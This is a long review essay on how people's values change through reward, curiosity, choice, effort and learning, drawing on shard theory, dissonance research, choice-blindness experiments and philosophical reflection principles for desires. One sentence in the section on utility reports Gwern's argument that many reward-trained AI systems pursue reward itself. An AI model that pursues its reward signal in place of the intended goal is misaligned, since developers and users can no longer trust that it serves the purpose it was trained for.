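Turner argues that the brain can't assign credit to what happened, because it has access to events only through its own states. If captors blindfolded you, told you that you were about to taste a lollipop, and then faked the smell, texture and taste with electrodes on your tongue, you would come to like lollipops more, rather than electrodes, because you were thinking about lollipops when the reward came.

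Turner gives an extreme example in which a villain straps you to a chair and stimulates your brain's reward circuits to turn you into an addict. In principle, you could protect your values by imagining that you were saving a puppy's life, vividly enough for your brain to mistakenly credit the reward to the rescue. The reward would then make you kinder. Turner doubts that people can do this, but he uses a milder version himself. When a friend praises something he wrote, he concentrates on the careful thinking that went into it, on the hunch that the praise will then strengthen that thinking rather than a craving for praise.

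If Turner is right, the content of an experience doesn't fully determine how it changes someone's values, because the change also depends on what the person is thinking about when the reward comes. Suppose two boys at the chess club win identical games with the same move, one thinking about the move and the other about the look on his opponent's face. The first should come to value chess, and the second beating people, which he could do just as well at table tennis. Researchers can use a lottery to choose who goes to the club, but that doesn't control what the pupils think about when they win. To test Turner's idea, researchers could randomly assign some pupils to describe their best move after each win and others to describe how it felt to beat someone, then see which group still plays chess when there is nobody to beat.

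### When learning itself is rewarding

None of this explains why a boy who is indifferent to chess, has no friends at the club and loses every game would feel any reward there. Curiosity is one possible explanation. *Merits of Curiosity*, by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, examines the hypothesis that brains generate their own rewards for exploring and learning. It cites experiments in which people risked an electric shock to find out how a magic trick worked, and others in which monkeys gave up juice to learn about rewards they would receive later.

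Researchers disagree about what triggers these rewards. Gruaz and colleagues compare several candidates in simulations, including novelty (meeting something one has rarely met), surprise (meeting something one didn't expect) and information gain (changing one's estimates of how the world works). Tossing a coin illustrates the difference between the last two. After a few hundred tosses, a person has little left to learn about the coin but still can't predict the next toss, so they would stop if they found information gain rewarding but could keep going if they found surprise rewarding.

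The computer scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, among others, have built programs that use prediction errors to decide what to explore. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes how the program by Oudeyer and his co-workers seeks out situations where it predicts that its errors will fall, which is called learning progress. Rewarding this progress rather than the size of the error keeps the program from getting stuck on unpredictable things.

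Suppose Jonas tries to guess his opponents' replies, and his average error halves each evening, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. His learning progress is then 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. If that is his only reward and the rate is again 0.2, chess changes in value as follows:

| Evening | Reward from learning | Value of chess afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.130 |
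| 3 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.116 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.035 |

Jonas goes from indifference to a mild liking for chess, although nobody gave him anything for playing. This makes learning progress the best candidate for a reward that works whatever people valued before. How much of it they get depends on what they already know and what they can learn, not on what they want. A strong player would learn little from playing beginners, and a boy who could make no sense of the positions would learn nothing.

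The value then falls, and by the tenth evening most of the liking has gone, because at that pace there is almost nothing left to learn. If learning is the only reward, the account predicts that interest will fade. The liking lasts only if another reward replaces it. If Jonas makes friends at the club, and their company adds 0.4 to each evening's reward from the fifth evening on, the value of chess reaches about 0.33 by the tenth evening and continues toward 0.4. But the credit for that added reward might belong to the friends, and whether chess gets any of it depends on what Jonas is thinking about when they make him laugh.

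A complex enough activity can also keep offering things to learn. People can master noughts and crosses in an afternoon, but they study chess for decades. If Jonas's error fell by a steady 0.05 every evening instead of halving, the value of chess would settle at 0.05 and stay there as long as he kept improving. Learning progress could explain why people stay attached to music or mathematics but drop most puzzles once they can solve them. It also helps explain why some people seek out difficulty, which is hard to explain on the ease account.

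Gershman builds fading into his own theory, in which people are drawn to goals that they expect to turn out better than their current estimates. A goal's attraction equals its true value, given how the person will pursue it, minus the value the person currently assigns to it. If a tournament is really worth 0.6 to Jonas but he puts it at 0.2, its attraction is 0.4. Once he learns its true value, the attraction is zero, and Gershman calls the goal "quenched". Because people keep doing things they know they enjoy, he also offers a mixed version that gives some weight to the true value itself. With a weight of a quarter on the true value and three quarters on the gap, the tournament's attraction starts at 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.45 and falls to 0.15 once Jonas learns its true value.

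Gershman cites experiments in which adults and four-year-olds preferred tasks on which they were improving. This is good evidence that people look for learning progress, but it doesn't show that they come to value what they learn about. As the theory predicts, someone may pick a puzzle because she is getting better at it and forget about it once she has solved it.

### Learning to find something beautiful

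A related theory, in Brielmann and Dayan's *Introducing a computational model of aesthetic value* (2021), combines the ease of processing that Reber and colleagues emphasise with the reward of learning. It treats the aesthetic value of an image or a sound as the sum of two parts. The first is the immediate pleasure of processing it easily. The second is the change in the reward the person can expect in future, because perceiving it has adjusted their senses and mind. Brielmann and Dayan measure this change by how far the experience reduces the mismatch between what the person's perception is tuned to and what the person expects to encounter over the long run.

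The two parts could combine as follows, using invented numbers. The first time Ines hears a string quartet, she finds it hard to follow but learns a lot, so ease contributes 1 point to her liking and learning contributes 3. By the fifth hearing, ease contributes 2.5 and learning 2, so the total rises from 4 to 4.5. By the thirtieth, ease contributes 3 and learning nothing, so the total falls to 3. Unlike Jonas's interest in the example above, her liking doesn't disappear, because the ease remains. Brielmann and Dayan's simulations reproduce findings on how exposure, complexity and symmetry affect people's aesthetic judgments.

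In a talk on the theory, Brielmann and Dayan describe aesthetic value as a sign of progress toward perceiving and predicting the world well. The relevant world is the one a person expects to live in. Oddly, this seems to imply that a pupil who learns he will spend a year at the chess club should get more out of the first evening than a pupil who is there for one night, even if they see the same games, because being able to read a chessboard will be useful to him all year. This difference doesn't require any change in the pupils' earlier values. But the theory covers only the appeal of sights and sounds.

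### Whether utility changes, or only estimates

Suppose the rewards have made Jonas want to play chess. Whether his utility function has changed depends on what the function is supposed to describe.

His utility function could describe the reward rule, meaning whatever determines how much reward each experience triggers. It would then be the same as before, because sugar, company and learning were always rewarding to him and he has only found out that chess evenings contain them. Stigler and Becker could accept this reading, in which the 0.488 is an estimate of future reward and his preference for chess derives from what he already found rewarding.

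His utility function could instead describe what he pursues. If he now plans his week around chess without thinking about how it will feel, then chess has moved up in his utility function, and reward was only the cause of the change.

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) explains why it is hard to choose between treating reward as an innate signal and treating it as the achievement of acquired goals. Because reward teaches the brain, it has to be simple enough for an innate signal to carry. Theorists also want it to be what people ultimately seek. If reward is the innate signal, then science and love are only means to the kind of signal that food and sex trigger, and the best possible life consists of pressing a button that produces it. Most people regard such a life as a sickness. If reward is instead the achievement of acquired goals, we need to explain how people acquired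 them. The natural answer is that they learned them, but on this account learning already requires a goal.

De Font-Reaulx's own solution treats reward as evidence about a fixed quantity, as Wentworth and Lorell do, but he adds that this works only if the signal is not systematically misleading. If what counts is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar, no amount of experience will make a person's estimates accurate. So even if Jonas's values were fixed, rewards could leave him permanently wrong about them.

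Turner takes the other side in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward shapes the learner's habits of thought and is not a kind of utility function. For example, rewarding someone for picking up rubbish strengthens the routines of noticing it, looking for it and putting it away, but doesn't show them how good a tidy street is. The post is about AI systems trained by reward, and its claim is disputed even for those systems. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued that a broad range of them do pursue reward itself.

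To examine the dispute in people, a researcher could run a test like the one with MacIntyre's candy and offer Jonas a harmless pill that gives him exactly the feeling of a good chess evening, without the chess. If he takes the pill and stops playing, he wanted the reward, and chess was a means to it. If he turns it down because he would play less chess, he pursues chess itself. He might also turn it down because he dislikes pills, so the researcher would have to offer a pill to people who love other things too. Many people say they would refuse, but what they say about an imaginary pill is weak evidence of what they would do.

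I think that if Jonas would refuse, his values have changed in the sense that matters here. His preference for chess would be fundamental, because the rewards would have caused it without giving him a reason for it, just as the letter caused the bereaved person's dislike of parties. If he would accept, he has only learned that chess gives him something he already wanted.

Gershman allows for a deeper change, in which the experience alters the reward rule itself. In his framework, people select their own goals, and reward comes from reaching them. He mentions that having a baby can radically alter what a person finds rewarding. If that happens, utility changes in both senses of the word.

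### The objection from heritability

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller accused shard theory of treating the newborn mind as close to a blank slate. If rewards shaped values this strongly, people who grew up with different rewards should differ greatly, and children of the same parents should be alike. Miller objected that studies of twins and adopted children show nearly the opposite. Political values are about 40 percent heritable, and food preferences, religiosity and moral attitudes are also partly heritable. Growing up in the same home often makes surprisingly little difference, and the heritability of many traits even increases as people get older and accumulate more experience.

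Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. The simplest way to estimate it is to compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half as much of the genetic variation. If identical twins' political views correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, the estimated heritability is twice the difference, or 40 percent. Shared upbringing accounts for another 20 percent, and everything else for the remaining 40. The method assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect political views.

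High heritability doesn't mean that experience has little effect. Moore and Shenk (2016) stress that heritability concerns variation across a population, not the causes at work in any one person. Suppose a school sends every pupil to the chess club, and this raises everyone's liking for chess by 2 points. The differences between pupils stay the same, so the heritability of liking chess does too, even though experience has changed every pupil. The researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar point in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* with the example of gay marriage, which most Americans once opposed and now accept, though their genes have hardly changed.

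Byrnes also argues that learning from reward helps explain why values are heritable. People inherit different reward rules, so one boy can love an evening that another finds miserable. A commenter on *Heritability five battles* remembers older children inventing a kidnapper who roamed the neighbourhood. The commenter was scared enough to ask about moving house and still felt minor anxiety about it as an adult, while less anxious children probably soon forgot the story. Consistent with Byrnes's argument, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) found in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* that a genetic score for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel bad, was related to people's whole pattern of values. A gene that affects how strongly people react to threats could affect what they value without containing any information about politics or religion.

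Byrnes also explains why parents have so little lasting influence. They can praise a child a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, and the child may not enjoy the praise. But a child who finds defiant thoughts exciting is rewarded for exactly those thoughts whenever they occur, perhaps thousands of times a day. Later, as adults move, change jobs and meet new people, they try many ways of living and settle into those that suit their own reward rule, which would make heritability rise with age.

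In reply to Miller, Pope guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait. He said shard theory is about how genes influence values and rules out only extreme genetic determinism. In the same discussion, Byrnes pointed out that he likes a particular brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour and perhaps 5,000 other things, and that there can't be a separate gene for each. Genes may give him a taste for sweetness and for certain landscapes, but he would probably like the river a bit more if he'd had his first kiss beside it.

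The estimates are also uncertain. According to Clearer Thinking, methods that use DNA directly often put heritability at half of what twin studies find, or less. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency* notes that attitudes may be an exception to the rule that shared upbringing hardly matters. But experience doesn't account for everything that genes and upbringing fail to explain, because the remainder also includes the effects of childhood infections, random events in the womb and survey questions that people misread.

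These replies refute the claim that heritable values can't come from reward. But Byrnes's version is a problem for anyone who thinks that a year at the chess club would change Jonas for good. If people keep drifting toward whatever suits their inherited reward rule, then a liking for chess produced by the club's biscuits and friendships should fade once he is free to spend his evenings elsewhere, unless chess happens to suit him. The same club would also shift some pupils toward chess and others away from it, because of inherited reward rules they had before they held any view about chess.

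## The view that people come to value what they have chosen or worked for

On this view, a person's own act changes their values because of how they make sense of it. Suppose that after the compulsory year, Jonas struggles to decide whether to spend his free evening on chess or drawing, and picks chess. A week later he values chess more and drawing less, although he hasn't played since choosing it, so neither reward nor familiarity can explain the change.

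Psychologists have proposed three mechanisms. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) holds that people feel discomfort when their thoughts and actions conflict. Once Jonas has picked chess, everything he likes about drawing and everything he dislikes about chess conflicts with his decision. He can ease the discomfort by thinking better of chess and worse of drawing. An easy decision would leave him with few such conflicts, so his opinions should hardly change.

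Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that this can happen without any discomfort. In his self-perception theory, people infer what they like from their own behavior, much as an outsider would. Suppose Jonas thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he likes chess. If he does, he would stay late at the club on 80 percent of evenings, and if he doesn't, on 40 percent. When he notices he has stayed late, the probability that he likes chess rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67 percent. If a teacher makes everyone stay late, Jonas learns nothing from staying, and the probability remains at 50 percent.

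The third mechanism, effort justification, builds on Festinger's idea. People feel uncomfortable when they have worked hard for something worthless, and they can ease this discomfort by deciding that it was worth the work.

If Bem is right, Jonas has changed only his belief about his own tastes, and his new preference is derived from that belief, even if the belief is false. If Festinger is right, one of Jonas's fundamental preferences has changed, because discomfort has caused him to prefer chess without giving him a reason to, just as the letter caused the bereaved person to avoid parties.

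### Rating, choosing and rating again

Jack Brehm ran the classic experiment in 1956. People rate a set of things, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls, and researchers call the sum of the two changes the spread. According to Lee and Holyoak (2023), the common explanation for the spread is dissonance.

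Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), showed that this design can produce a spread among people whose tastes never change. Suppose 100 people each rate two posters at 5 out of 10. These ratings are imprecise, and each person's true rating is 6 for one poster and 4 for the other. Then 80 people choose the poster they prefer, and 20 choose the other by mistake. Everyone rates the posters again, this time accurately.

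| What they took | People | Chosen poster's rating | Rejected poster's rating | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poster they really prefer | 80 | 5, then 6 | 5, then 4 | +2 |
| The other poster | 20 | 5, then 4 | 5, then 6 | −2 |

The average spread is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points, even though nobody has changed their mind. The researcher labelled the poster each person picked as "chosen", and it was usually the one that would have scored higher in a more accurate rating anyway.

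Chen and Risen's general proof assumes that ratings are imprecise but right on average, and that people choose what they prefer more often than not. Among people who first rated poster A above poster B by a certain gap, those who go on to choose A probably like it more, relative to B, than those who choose B. In the second ratings, the gap should therefore be above average among people who chose A and below average among people who chose B. Chen and Risen take the average gap to be the same as in the first ratings, so A gains on B among those who chose A, B gains on A among those who chose B, and both changes count as positive spread.

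But the average gap doesn't have to stay the same, as Alós-Ferrer and Shi pointed out in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*. Suppose people rate A at 6 and B at 4 but really like them at 5.5 and 4.5, and 80 percent choose A. When they rate again accurately, the gap shrinks from 2 to 1. The spread is −1 for people who chose A and +1 for people who chose B, which averages −0.6. The theorem is therefore false as stated, though Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove it for pairs with identical first ratings, like the two posters. They accept that the design is flawed, but argue that decades of positive spreads remain informative because the flaw doesn't always make spreads positive. Their own simulations weaken this defence, because the flaw did produce positive spreads for pairs with very close ratings, and dissonance researchers usually pick close pairs.

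Chen and Risen also measured the problem directly. They asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose between the two rankings, and their average spread was 2.20 places. The other half chose after both rankings, and their spread was 1.75 places, even though they had not yet made the choice that was supposed to cause it. The difference was not significant. In a second experiment, 100 students knew that they would get the print they chose. The spreads were 1.94 and 0.94 respectively, and the difference narrowly missed significance. About four fifths of the apparent effect in the first experiment, and about half in the second, therefore occurred without the choice.

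The same mistake can affect studies that measure choices instead of ratings. Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) let four-year-olds choose between two stickers they had liked equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third one. Only 37 percent took the rejected sticker, as if rejecting it had made children like it less. But there are six possible orders of preference among stickers A, B and C, and a child who picks A over B probably has one of three: ABC, ACB or CAB. Only the first ranks B above C. If all six orders were equally common, children whose tastes never changed would take B over C about a third of the time.

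In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated participants with fixed tastes. Their ratings of chosen and rejected options still moved clearly apart after hard choices, but hardly at all after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, so older experiments that found it are not good evidence for the theory.

### Blind choices

One solution is to have people choose without knowing what they are choosing between. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate how happy they would be to holiday at each of 80 destinations. The researchers then told participants that two destinations would flash up too briefly to notice, and asked them to pick the left or the right one. In fact, only meaningless symbols flashed up. After each pick, two destinations appeared, with a star above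 the one on the side the participant had picked. Most pairs were of destinations the participant had rated equally.

Ratings of the "chosen" destinations then rose, though by no more than about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Ratings of the rejected ones didn't fall. In two other groups, of 19 and 20 people, a computer openly picked the destinations at random, and the ratings didn't change.

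The blind choices come close to what the boldest claim requires, because people came to value a destination more even though their earlier preferences had no part in selecting it. However, this happened only when they believed they had chosen it themselves. The draw that sent Jonas to the chess club was more like the computer choosing for them. On this view, simply being sent there would not change his opinion of chess, but believing he had chosen the club would have raised it slightly. An experiment that openly assigns activities by lottery therefore removes much of this mechanism, so failing to find a shift there wouldn't be evidence against the view.

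Pooled results suggest that the effect of choice is real but smaller than psychologists used to think. Its size is usually given as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Izuma and Murayama combined four experiments with corrected designs and got a d of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis that didn't correct for the flaw. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found a d of 0.40 (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence that unpublished failures explained the result. The effect may also extend beyond what people report. *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change* (2010) used a corrected design and found that choosing changed both people's ratings and activity in the striatum, a brain area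 involved in reward.

*Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), however, found no such effect in a large, preregistered online experiment on decisions about risk, in which participants had money at stake. The real stakes might explain this, although Chen and Risen's second experiment had real prizes and its results leaned towards an effect. It may matter more that a gamble with known odds leaves little to reinterpret, while someone who has just "chosen" Greece can start thinking about the beaches.

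### When people are told they picked what they had rejected

Blind choices mostly involve options that people like about equally. Choice-blindness experiments go further by leading people to believe they chose an option other than the one they preferred.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had *not* picked and asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed only a third of these swaps, including those they reported afterwards. In the other cases, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Participants then rated both faces, chose again from all the pairs and finally rated every face on its own.

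People picked the same face again 93 percent of the time when there had been no swap, but only 57 percent of the time after a swap. In the final ratings, on a ten-point scale, they rated the face they had originally picked 1.2 points above the other if there had been no swap, and only 0.2 points above it if there had (d = 0.73).

This is stronger evidence than Brehm's design can give. When someone chooses a poster they already like, a later preference for it could come from the choice or from the liking. Here, people chose one face but believed they had chosen the other, and their later preference moved toward the face they believed they had chosen. The swaps were also random, so prior tastes can't explain the difference.

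A second experiment, with 40 new participants, tested whether looking at the swapped face for longer could explain the result. When participants looked at the rejected face for ten seconds but knew they had rejected it, they stuck with their original choice 78 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent after a swap.

Right after a swap, people rated the face they had originally rejected about a third of a point higher, on average, than the one they had picked. By the second round of choices, this reversal had disappeared across all swaps, though the original preferences were still weaker than usual. For the swaps that people missed, the repeat rate was only 44 percent, but this figure exaggerates the effect because people with a weak preference were probably more likely to miss the swap. Some people may also have chosen the face they had just praised aloud in order to be consistent. That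 explanation works less well for the final ratings, which people gave one face at a time.

Johansson and colleagues favour Bem's explanation over Festinger's. In related work they measured the width of people's pupils, which widen with surprise and mental effort. The pupils widened when people noticed a swap, but after a missed swap they were no wider than after an ordinary choice, so there was no sign of the discomfort that is supposed to drive dissonance.

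If Bem is right, these people reasonably concluded that they liked the second face because they falsely believed they had chosen it. A researcher could test this by revealing the trick before the final ratings. People who had only inferred that they liked the second face should then go back to preferring the first. If they still preferred the second, the false belief would have changed their tastes themselves, not just their opinion of them. Johansson and colleagues revealed the trick only at the end, so their results don't show which would happen.

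Judging strangers' faces is very different from valuing a cause or a way of life, but the same research group has found that people also miss swaps in their answers to moral questions, and that the method can change how they intend to vote a week before an election. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, report lasting shifts after people came to hold false beliefs about their own views. The paper also cites a study that followed people for nearly four decades and found that their party loyalties hardly changed. Both findings can be true if people rarely get false feedback about their politics, and if the false beliefs change their opinions on single issues more than their loyalties.

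### Working for something one didn't choose

Since a draw sent Jonas to the club, effort is a more promising explanation for him than choice. The best-known evidence comes from Aronson and Mills (1959), who found that people who went through a severe initiation to join a group liked it more than people who went through a mild one. Chen and Risen think this result avoids their criticism, because everyone in both conditions agreed to the initiation. If a quarter of the people had refused the severe initiation, those who stayed would have been unusually keen on the group from the start.

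But the participants agreed to the initiation. In an experiment by Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967), people who chose to write an essay against their own opinion moved toward the essay's position more than people who had to write it. Someone who had no choice can explain the work by pointing to whoever made them do it. So effort justification predicts little change from the hours Jonas had to spend at the club. It could apply to work he took on himself, such as studying openings at home, but boys who do that probably already enjoy chess.

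Small sacrifices can make people like something more even when they don't know what they will get in return. Coppin and co-workers gave people money to pay for half of a series of smells, but people had to decide whether to pay before knowing which smell came next. They rated the smells they had paid for as more pleasant, both immediately and a week later. Johansson and colleagues consider this effort justification, since nobody chose between two smells. People's earlier tastes can't explain which smells they came to like more, although they still decided for themselves when to pay.

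### How long the change lasts

The claim that one choice can change preferences for years rests on *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012). Participants rated holiday destinations, chose between pairs of them, and rated them again a few minutes later and two and a half to three years later. After hard choices, ratings of the chosen destinations had risen at both times (d = 1.64 after a few minutes and 1.34 after the long delay). In a control group, where a computer made the choices, ratings didn't shift to match the choices.

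Of the 39 people in the first part of the study, only 18 came back, nine from each group, so the long-term figure is very imprecise. To estimate how much the flaw Chen and Risen identified contributed, the researchers had the control group make their own choices at the end. Izuma and Murayama object that choices made three years later may be more or less erratic than choices made on the first day, which would make the two groups hard to compare. They also note that the study reports no significant difference between these groups in the long-term ratings.

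Even if the result is right, no participants had visited a destination because of a choice they made in the experiment. Sharot and colleagues cite earlier research by Vroom and Deci, in which people's inflated opinion of what they had chosen fell once they experienced it. If Jonas picks chess and then finds the evenings dull, having chosen it may not keep his opinion of chess high for long.

*The Elasticity of Preferences* found much less persistence. Participants said how much they valued the separate features of the options, then repeated the task six to eight weeks later. As they leaned toward an option, they came to value its features more. By the second session, their preferences had returned almost to where they started, then shifted again to support the new choice, whether or not it was the same as the first. An earlier study with job offers, *Construction of Preferences by Constraint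 Satisfaction*, found that such shifts begin while people are still making up their minds, which doesn't fit the idea that people only start to justify a decision after making it.

For example, suppose someone rates the importance of a short commute at 5 out of 10. As she leans toward a job near her home, her rating rises to 6.5. Two months later, it is back at 5. She then leans toward a distant job with a better office, and her rating falls to 4.

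The two sets of results can both be correct, because they measure different things. A person could still like Greece after the importance they give to beaches has returned to normal. But the importance people give to features such as beaches or a short commute, which did return to normal, is closer to what we usually mean by their values. On this evidence, a single choice changes what people value for weeks at most, though its effect on their opinion of the thing they chose may last longer.

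### Whether earlier preferences have to be weak

In *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems shape what people want, Kanwal and Tran (2026) read the later research as showing that choices change preferences most often when those preferences are weak or uncertain. Bem's theory would explain this. If Jonas is 50 percent sure that he likes chess, staying late raises the figure to 67 percent. If he is 95 percent sure that he doesn't like it, staying late raises the probability that he does only from 5 to about 10 percent.

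Experiments in which close choices produced the largest spread can't settle the matter, because the flaw Chen and Risen identified produces the same result. Choice blindness gives mixed evidence. Most of the preferences in the face experiment can't have been very weak, since people repeated 93 percent of their choices when there was no swap. But people who noticed a swap stuck with their first choice 83 percent of the time. Their preferences may have been stronger, or noticing the swap may have stopped them from forming a false belief.

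Choosing may also make a weak preference more stable without making the person like anything more. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) exposed 84 students to annoying noises that varied in loudness, length and the payment for listening. Some students only read descriptions of the noises, some also heard them, and others chose between pairs. Preferences became stable fastest among students who faced hard trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more money. These students learned which noises they would accept for which payment, but this does not mean that they came to value noise.

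If choices mainly affect weak preferences, they could make an indifferent boy a little keener on chess but would have little effect on Ines, who dislikes it. Still, a small effect may be enough to start with, because biased assimilation can make Jonas keener only once he has some slight liking for chess. A choice he made almost at random could give him that liking.

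## Whether a shift that could be foreseen can still count as learning

Suppose a school has chosen its chess club members by lottery for years, and the headmaster knows that the members' liking for chess rises by an average of 2 points over the year. If the club only shows boys how much they like chess, it is odd that he can predict which way their average opinion will move, since some boys should be pleasantly surprised and others disappointed.

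The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this idea precise for beliefs in 1984 with the reflection principle, under which a person's present degree of belief should equal the average of the degrees of belief they might reach later, weighted by how likely each one is. In an example from Pettigrew, someone is sure that tomorrow they will be either 60 or 70 percent confident of rain on Saturday, and thinks the two equally likely, so they should be 65 percent confident today. If they were only 50 percent confident, they would already know that tomorrow's evidence will raise their confidence, and would have no reason to wait for it.

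The same arithmetic applies to values when a person is learning about a fixed taste. Ines has never been to an opera. She thinks an evening there is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to her, so she should value it at 6 now. After her first visit she will value it at 10 or 2, which also average 6. She knows her valuation will move by 4 points, but not in which direction. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* uses this condition, that the expected later valuation equals the current one, to distinguish changes in beliefs about a fixed taste from real changes in preference.

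Learning can produce very large changes in how much a person values something. Pettigrew describes Effie, who is twenty and indifferent about joining the army. She values joining at 5, the same as staying a civilian, but she has noticed that people her age end up feeling strongly one way or the other. Suppose an army career is really worth either 9 or 1, and that by thirty she will be 90 percent sure which. She will then value it at either 8.2 or 1.8, and if the two are equally likely, the average is still 5.

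However, the average would also stay at 5 if growing up simply made half of all Effies love soldiering and the other half hate it. So a steady average does not prove that people are learning, though a predictable rise is evidence that they are not learning ideally.

Researchers can easily misread such averages if they survey only the people who still go to the opera after a year. Most of those people will have found it worth 10, so the average will seem to have risen by 4 points. It also matters who could foresee the rise. The headmaster may know that the club has an excellent teacher, while the new boys don't. Each year's boys would then be pleasantly surprised, even though they had reasoned well from what they knew.

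One remedy is to tell the boys about earlier years before asking how much they value chess. A boy who believes the headmaster's figures and thinks his own taste is fixed should raise his valuation at once, and on average it should not rise further during the year. Another boy who believes the figures might not regard the coming change as learning. He might reply that he will have changed by the end of the year, but that chess is worth no more to him today.

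### Later selves a person has no reason to trust

Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, can make a binding promise that a tenth of his pension will go to charity. He wants to do it, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. On the objectivist account, valuing something means judging it to be truly worthwhile, so he can foresee which way his opinion will move. By the reflection principle, he is therefore irrational, because he should already hold the opinion he expects to reach.

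Pettigrew thinks this verdict is wrong. Someone who has just swallowed magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will be convinced they are floating in outer space, but that gives them no reason to believe it now. He therefore weakens the principle so that people should defer to their later opinions only if those opinions will be rational and reached by a rational process. Fernando expects to drift rather than to become better informed, so the weaker principle allows him to sign.

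The weaker principle still makes the learning account harder to defend. If a boy can foresee that he will value chess more, then either he should value it more already or something other than rational learning will cause the change. People sometimes expect their own values to change in a way that isn't rational learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that it will cause him to lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing.

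Other people welcome a change they foresee. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time, but he would like to care about frivolity a little more. He is sure that if he spends time with his friend Gail, his preferences will gradually move toward hers. Someone who sees this shift as learning could say that Giang already suspects frivolity is worth more than he feels it is. But he may just want to become a different sort of person, without suspecting this.

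### Two reflection principles for desires

Applying the principle to values in this way assumes that how much people want a thing equals how good they expect it to be. Many philosophers think David Lewis showed that this assumption contradicts standard decision theory. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that Lewis relied on a condition that is inconsistent with the version of the theory he used.

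In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) states a rule for desires, Desire Reflection, under which an option should be as desirable to a person now as they expect it to be later, on average. The idea is that rational people should not be able to foresee that they will regret their decisions.

Arntzenius supports this with an example about breakfast. Someone gets orange juice each morning by default, and would pay 10 cents today to have coffee the day after tomorrow instead. They know that tomorrow they will pay another 10 cents to switch back. A merchant could therefore take 20 cents from them and still give them orange juice. Arntzenius admits that they could foresee this and refuse the first trade, but he still finds such foreseeable switches worrying.

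His better argument is for the narrower rule that new evidence alone should never cause a foreseeable shift. If a friend wants exactly what you want, started with the same beliefs, and has since learned more, you should surely take their advice, even if they can't tell you what they learned. A later self who differs from you only in having learned more is in the same position as that friend. The argument doesn't apply to a later self who wants different things.

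Desire Reflection allows people to foresee a change of taste. Arntzenius's example is someone who prefers the taste of bananas today and knows that tomorrow they will prefer oranges. The rule only forbids them from wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow they will want an orange for it. So if Jonas at fourteen expects to love chess at fifteen, he may already want chess evenings for that year. His desire for those evenings then doesn't rise when he turns fifteen, even though his taste has changed completely. A researcher who asks him at both ages how much he wants those evenings could therefore miss the change, while asking "how much do you like chess?" could reveal a rise that doesn't violate Desire Reflection.

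Schwarz shows in *Desire Reflection* that Arntzenius's rule fails even for people who learn perfectly. Mary can buy a lottery ticket for 1 dollar that gives her a 50 percent chance of winning 1,000 dollars. If she doesn't buy it, she still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning through an administrative error. Buying is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499 dollars to her, and not buying is worth 10 cents, so she buys.

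Later, Mary has forgotten whether she bought a ticket, and she learns whether she has won. If she has won, she will hope she didn't buy a ticket, since she would then have 1,000 dollars rather than 999. If she hasn't won, she will also hope she didn't buy one, since she would then have lost nothing rather than 1 dollar. She can foresee that she will hope this either way, and she is still right to buy the ticket.

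Her case breaks Arntzenius's rule. When Mary is nearly certain that she will buy, she expects a 50 percent chance of winning, so she expects to value not having bought at about 500 dollars on average. But she now values not buying at 10 cents, because she will almost certainly not win if she doesn't buy.

Schwarz instead defends a conditional rule. On the supposition that you will later desire something to a certain degree, you should desire it to that degree now. Mary satisfies this rule because she will consider not having bought a ticket worth 1,000 dollars only if she has won, and winning without having paid for a ticket is worth 1,000 dollars.

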